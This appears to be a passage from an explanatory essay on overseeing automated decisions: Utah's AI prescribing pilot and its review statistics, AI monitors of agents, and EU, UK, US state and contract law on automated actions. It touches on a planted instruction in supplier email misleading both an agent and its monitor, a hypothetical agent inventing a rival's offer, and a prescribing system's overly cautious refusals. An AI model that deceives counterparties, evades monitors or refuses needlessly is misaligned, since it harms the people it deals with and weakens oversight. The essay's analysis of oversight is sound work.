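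**The system must stay the same.** Doctronic's reviewers found that 31% of the system's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and one of its chief executives said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier cases would then come from a different version of the system. In Nolla's case, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to give written approval for changes to the company's proposal. The approval step would be a good time to check which earlier results still apply.

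**The reviewers must notice errors.** If they notice only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes about 3/(n × d). If a reviewer notices 40% of errors, the limit rises from 3% to about 7.4% after 100 clean cases, and from 0.6% to 1.5% after 500. Two such reviewers would together notice 64% if their mistakes were independent, which would lower the limit for 100 cases to about 4.6%. But their mistakes may not be independent, because both doctors may be looking at the same poor photograph.

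KSL quotes Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, as saying that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A hundred live patients add few cases to that total, but they provide evidence about customers taking their own pictures, which the earlier tests may not have covered.

### What monthly samples can find

Once Nolla has more than 500 patients, the sample serves a different purpose. It can reveal a large change in the number of errors, but it will probably miss any particular mistake. Suppose the software issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of them are wrong, and doctors review 100 chosen at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is about 35%. If a faulty update raises the number of errors to 50, the chance that the sample contains none of them falls below 1%.

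The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. If Nolla issues only 50 prescriptions in a month, a 10% review covers five, and finding no errors in those five is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. Doctors would need to combine several months of reviews or review more than the minimum.

A random 10% sample has only a one-in-ten chance of including any given severe error, so the state adds targeted checks. Doctors must immediately review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement. Independent auditors examine decision logs and test the hard stops. The shop could similarly read every email that leads to a complaint and a random tenth of the rest.

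### Using AI to monitor AI

Software can check everything an agent does, which no manager has time to do. In 2025 Gartner used the term "guardian agents" for AI that reviews other systems' content or tracks or blocks their actions. It predicted that these products would make up at least 10% to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, though market share doesn't measure how well they work.

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to what causes the agent's errors, two harmful actions get through. Now suppose four of the 20 come from something that causes errors in both models, such as a misleading sentence in the supplier's email. The monitor misses all four and 10% of the other 16, so between five and six get through. A second monitor of the same kind would reduce that only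 to about four.

More monitoring of the same kind can't remove shared errors, but checking against different information can. A program that compares the email with the shop's record of suppliers' offers will find an invented offer even if every language model rates the sentence as plausible. A monitor from another developer may also help, although models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. If the monitor reads the same supplier emails as the agent, a planted instruction could mislead both. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

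False alarms also take up the manager's time. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, she gets about 38 alarms a month, and nearly half are real. If the agent improves until only two in 1,000 actions are harmful, she gets about 22 alarms and only one in twelve is real, which can make the warnings easier to ignore.

There is little research on how these methods perform together. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found 21 peer-reviewed works on governing AI agents and labelled only one empirical. One of the others proposes using language models as overseers.

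### What each method costs and who acts

The table gives rough monthly figures for the shop, assuming 1,000 actions and one to five minutes for each review.

| Method | Manager's time | Other costs | Who acts when there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 17 hours | Delays every order | The manager, before the action |
| Limits | About an hour to keep them current | Block some good orders | The purchasing account |
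| Approval for 20 serious actions | Under 2 hours | Delays those actions | The manager or a deputy |
| Live monitoring by a person | Available whenever the agent runs | Interrupts other work | Whoever is on duty |
| Logs and reversal | Little until something goes wrong | Storage, cancellation and return fees | The manager and the supplier |
| Auditing 100 actions | 5 hours | Finds problems late | The manager, by changing the limits |
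| AI monitor | About 2 hours for 38 alarms | Running a second model | The monitor blocks; the manager decides what follows |

Limits take so little effort that they can be used almost everywhere. Continuous human monitoring takes the most staff time because someone has to be available even when nothing happens, so it makes sense mainly when mistakes are severe and develop slowly enough to stop. The shop could reasonably combine the weekly spending limit, approval for the few serious actions and a monthly audit. If the agent runs only in business hours, the manager may not need anyone on duty at night.

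An alarm is useful only if a particular person has to respond to it. The shop needs a named manager and a deputy who each have the authority and the password to stop the agent alone. If neither responds within 15 minutes, the software should suspend purchases automatically. Someone also has to know how to order stock by hand, which becomes less likely the longer the agent has done the job.

In Utah, Nolla is responsible for monitoring its own system. A physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board oversees the reviews. This arrangement followed the board's protest that nobody had consulted it about Doctronic. The company must report any severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. A report pauses automatic prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing every case. The Utah Office of AI Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains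 nothing by passing fewer cases to a person.

The procedure depends on Nolla learning about the event, but a patient with a bad reaction may go to another doctor and never tell the company. It also depends on having enough doctors. If the software were issuing 2,000 prescriptions a month and doctors were reviewing 200, a return to full review would immediately require ten times as many reviews. Unless Nolla kept doctors in reserve, its patients would have to wait.

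## How law treats decisions and actions no person made

Nolla's duties come from an agreement with one state about one product, but most automated systems fall under general laws. The drafters of those laws had to decide in advance which outputs to regulate and how much a person must do before a decision counts as human. AI and data protection laws set these rules mainly for decisions about people, while contract law set them for actions such as placing an order, long before language models could place orders.

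### Four outputs in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The first three roughly match predictive, generative and prescriptive analytics. A decision differs from a recommendation only in what happens next. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the example of a recruitment system that suggests a candidate for people to evaluate. The suggestion becomes a decision if software applies it automatically. Similarly, the order for 67 units is a recommendation when it appears on the manager's screen and a decision when the Sunday program sends it to the supplier.

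Purely descriptive software, such as a dashboard of total sales, falls outside the definition. So does software that performs no better than a basic statistical rule, and the guidelines give the example of a program that predicts a store's daily sales of an item from the average. The shop's forecast is only slightly more elaborate, and the newsvendor rule is a formula that people wrote. The Sunday program could therefore buy stock every week without approval and still not be an AI system under the Act, whereas a language model that only drafts emails would be one. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle the question.

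Meeting the definition has few consequences by itself. The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no obligations under the Act. What matters is mostly the use:

| Output | Example | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A loan applicant's credit score | High-risk, because lending to individuals is a listed use |
| Recommendation | A ranking of job applicants | High-risk, because hiring is a listed use |
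| Decision | An automatic refusal of the loan | High-risk for the same reason; data protection law may also apply |
| Content | The email to the supplier | Transparency duties |

A forecast of demand for the shop's stock is also a prediction, but it isn't a listed use. Fraud detection isn't one either, and the Act expressly excludes it from the entry on credit scoring.

*EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of guidelines the Commission drafted in May 2026, explains that a high-risk system remains high-risk even when a person is involved, because human involvement can't change the purpose the system was built for. The Act exempts some systems that play only a minor or preparatory part in a decision, but never those that profile people. The draft also treats several agents working towards one high-risk purpose as a single system, so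 a bank couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent score applicants and another send the refusals.

Article 50's duties for content have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, developers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so software can detect their origin. The duty doesn't cover short sequences of numbers or messages that only machines read, so the figure 67 and the agent's tool call need no mark. The email to the supplier might need one, unless it qualifies for a narrow exemption for business use.

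An agent that talks to people must also disclose that it is artificial. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the agent must say on whose behalf it is acting too. In the EU, Muse would have had to tell Robb's buyer that an AI was negotiating for Robb. The shop's agent would not have to make these disclosures if it dealt only with the supplier's ordering system.

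Human review does change the rules for one kind of content: AI-generated text that firms publish to inform the public on matters such as politics or health. Firms must label this text unless somebody has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance of the text, not just its spelling.

### Human oversight under Article 14

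Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what those people must be able to do: understand the system's limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

This requires that people be able to intervene, but a system's outputs can still take effect without individual approval. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

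Article 14 also names automation bias and requires developers to help overseers "remain aware" of it. Awareness is a weak remedy, since even physicians with 20 hours of AI training followed errors planted in AI output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* objects that the duty falls mainly on the developer, although much of the bias comes from the workplace, where the firm using the system sets deadlines and caseloads.

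These requirements do not bind anyone yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use on those dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For example, a credit-scoring system that a bank installed in November 2027 would not come under Article 14 unless its design later changed significantly.

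### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't depend on the technique used, so it can cover a loan refusal made by a simple formula, even if the formula isn't an AI system.

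Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

For years, a firm could hope to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, made this much harder. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores for the probability that a person will repay, which it calculates by assigning people to groups with similar characteristics. A lender refused credit to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA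 disclosed the score and the outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights as a trade secret, adding that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, so OQ sued the authority in Wiesbaden, where the court referred the case to the CJEU.

The CJEU held that the word "decision" in Article 22 was broad enough to include calculating a probability. The calculation was automated profiling, so no person took part in it. Article 22 also requires a significant effect on the applicant, which depended on what lenders did with the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score in granting, refusing or ending a contract.

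The CJEU also wanted to close a gap that could have left applicants without an explanation. If the score only counted as preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing. The lender might owe one, but Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that it would generally not have the information.

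The judgment didn't outlaw credit scoring. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if no one invokes it, but the exceptions remain. The case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as covering scores even when bank employees took part, because the employees nearly always followed the scores. That seems right, and it means a prediction can still count as the decision when a person handles the case afterwards. But nobody yet knows how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly", and a high rate of agreement doesn't settle it. Suppose a bank employee refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores. She may be copying the score, or she may be reading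 each file and reaching the same conclusion. The bank could find out by giving her 200 similar files with the score removed. If she refuses 190 of them, the score changes little, but if she refuses 120, it accounts for roughly 76 of the 196 refusals.

Article 22 may soon become looser, because a pending package of amendments would change when automation counts as necessary for a contract. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights, writing with payment firms in mind, objects that a firm could then justify automation just by building its service around it (*The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have agreed a negotiating position on the package, but talks have to wait until the European Parliament has one too.

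### How much a person has to do

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law in February 2026, tries to define what the CJEU left vague. A decision is now solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation. The Act also reverses the default, so firms may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people, let them object and provide human intervention on request. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

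California's more specific rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making in fields such as lending, housing and hiring, and firms must comply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If any of these conditions is not met, the decision counts as automated, and the firm must usually offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn it.

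Colorado's 2024 AI law never took effect. Legislators delayed it, an AI developer challenged it in court with the federal government's support, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the new law covers any output that "materially influences" an important decision about a person. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A decision is still covered if a person carefully reviews the output before it is made. Anyone who receives a bad outcome can then ask for a review by a trained person with the power to override it.

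The detailed rules were still an interim draft in late October. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complained that firms would see the final version only shortly before the deadline. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve more months in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The state's attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

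The four tests lead to different results for a bank employee who confirms loan refusals. The table includes two such employees, both with authority to approve the loan. The hurried one looks only at the score, while the careful one studies the whole file and often disagrees with the score.

| Law | Hurried employee | Careful employee |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The score is probably an automated decision | Probably not |
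| UK | Probably solely automated | Human decision |
| California | Automated, because she ignores other information | Human decision |
| Colorado | Covered | Covered if the score still affects the outcome |

Colorado's approach is easier to apply because a regulator doesn't have to determine how much thought a person gave a decision. But it excludes tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer. This is harder to defend, because a generated summary that omits an applicant's good repayment record can sway the reviewer as much as a low score.

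California's conditions describe what a reviewer does and knows, which is a better test than whether someone signed off. But an employee could meet all three conditions and still miss most errors, as many experts did in the studies of review. Under all four laws, a reviewer's involvement can count even if the firm has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

The EU requires a person to make some decisions. Under its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, only a person may suspend or dismiss a delivery rider or driver who works through an app. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) writes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that the directive also provides human review of decisions that automated systems take or support, so workers needn't prove that a computer decided alone.

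### Programs that make contracts

All these rules concern decisions about people, so they don't cover an order for stock, but American contract law does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to messages without review by an individual. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or what terms they reached. An electronic agent and a person can also form one.

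This statute, more than twenty years older than the term "generative analytics", describes the second property of such systems, acting without a human decision. It does not mention creating content, and it fits the Sunday program as well as the language model. The official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn and act autonomously, and left the courts to adapt the law to them.

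The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) updated the same approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which expressly covers AI. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Each action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

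Official guidance on agents is newer and sparser. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework, which Raji and Bashir considered the only formal one devoted to agentic AI. It describes agents by their ability to plan and act over several steps towards a user's goal, and calls on organisations to limit an agent's risks beforehand and keep people meaningfully accountable. The EU has since covered agents within its broader guidelines on disclosure and high-risk systems.

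### The mistaken order

Suppose the shop's agent orders 670 units instead of 67, and the supplier's system accepts. At 5 a unit, the bill is 3,350 instead of 335. With the 90 units already in stock, the shop now has more than five weeks' supply. In a state with the 1999 Act, the exchange between the two programs has formed a contract, and the manager can't escape it by saying she never saw the order.

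The Act lets an individual cancel an error she made while dealing with another party's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it, provided she reports the error promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. This rule could help a buyer who typed an extra zero on an ordering page with no confirmation step, but not one whose agent added the zero, because an agent isn't an individual.

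The shop could also cancel the order if it and the supplier had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation code for orders above 100 units, and only the supplier had failed to follow it, provided the procedure would have caught the error. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies. American courts may release a party from a serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it. A supplier that has received weekly orders for 50 to 110 units for years has good reason to question one for 670, but no reason to question one for 107. Under a similar rule in the UNCITRAL model law, the supplier can't rely on an action if it should have realised that the shop could not reasonably have expected that action.

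When the supplier also uses a program, a court must decide whose knowledge counts as the supplier's. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, one trader's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote the trading software, from the time he wrote it until the trades happened. He hadn't known that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, so the exchange had no right to cancel. On this reasoning, the supplier's automatic acceptance could well bind the shop to buy 670 units, because nobody at the supplier was thinking about the order.

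The court could reason this way because the software was deterministic, meaning the same inputs would always have produced the same price. This reasoning works for the Sunday program, but a language model's developer never wrote the rule that produced a particular order, so the developer's state of mind reveals very little about that order. A test based on what the other side should have noticed, as in the model law, suits such systems better.

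False content can cause a different legal problem. If the agent orders the right 67 units but wins a discount by inventing a rival's offer, the false claim harms the supplier. American contract law generally lets a party cancel a contract it entered because of an important false statement, even an innocent one. The same rule would apply if the manager had approved the email without noticing the false claim, because her approval would not change what the email said.

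### Whether anyone is responsible

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the best-known version of the claim that nobody is responsible for some of what a machine does. Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Nobody can fully predict and control a machine that learns, so in some cases it would be unjust to blame either its maker or its user.

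The law often holds people and companies liable for actions they did not decide on. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless accident even if it decided nothing about the journey. Contract law binds a shop to the orders its agent places because the shop chose to use the agent, and Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's error. These rules determine who bears a loss, since someone must bear it even if no one deserves blame.

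The argument is stronger as a claim about blame, but it is still too broad. The manager could easily have predicted that an agent with an unlimited account might one day order far too many units, even if she couldn't have predicted an order for exactly 670. She could have set a limit in minutes, and she is to blame for not doing so, even though she made no decision about the order. If she had set sensible limits and tested the agent, and a freak error had still occurred within those limits, there might be nobody to blame, as with many accidents.

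The claim does identify a real problem wherever the law depends on what somebody knew or intended. Fraud normally requires a person who knows a statement is false or doesn't care whether it is true. When the agent invents a rival's offer, there may be no such person, so the supplier may be able to cancel the contract but not prove fraud. If the manager had seen the agent make things up before and ignored it, the case against her would be much stronger.

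Legal responsibility can also be hard to enforce. SCHUFA withheld the details of its scoring from OQ and said that its customers made the decisions. Legislators have begun to address this by assigning duties to particular firms. Colorado's new law voids any contract term that shifts the cost of a firm's own discrimination onto someone else. For products sold after 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It covers only individuals, for injury, property damage and loss of personal data.

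It therefore doesn't help the shop with the 603 unwanted units, and the shop, rather than the supplier, will probably bear the loss. The shop's contract with the company that sold the agent determines whether the shop can recover the loss from that company, but software vendors usually limit what they will pay.
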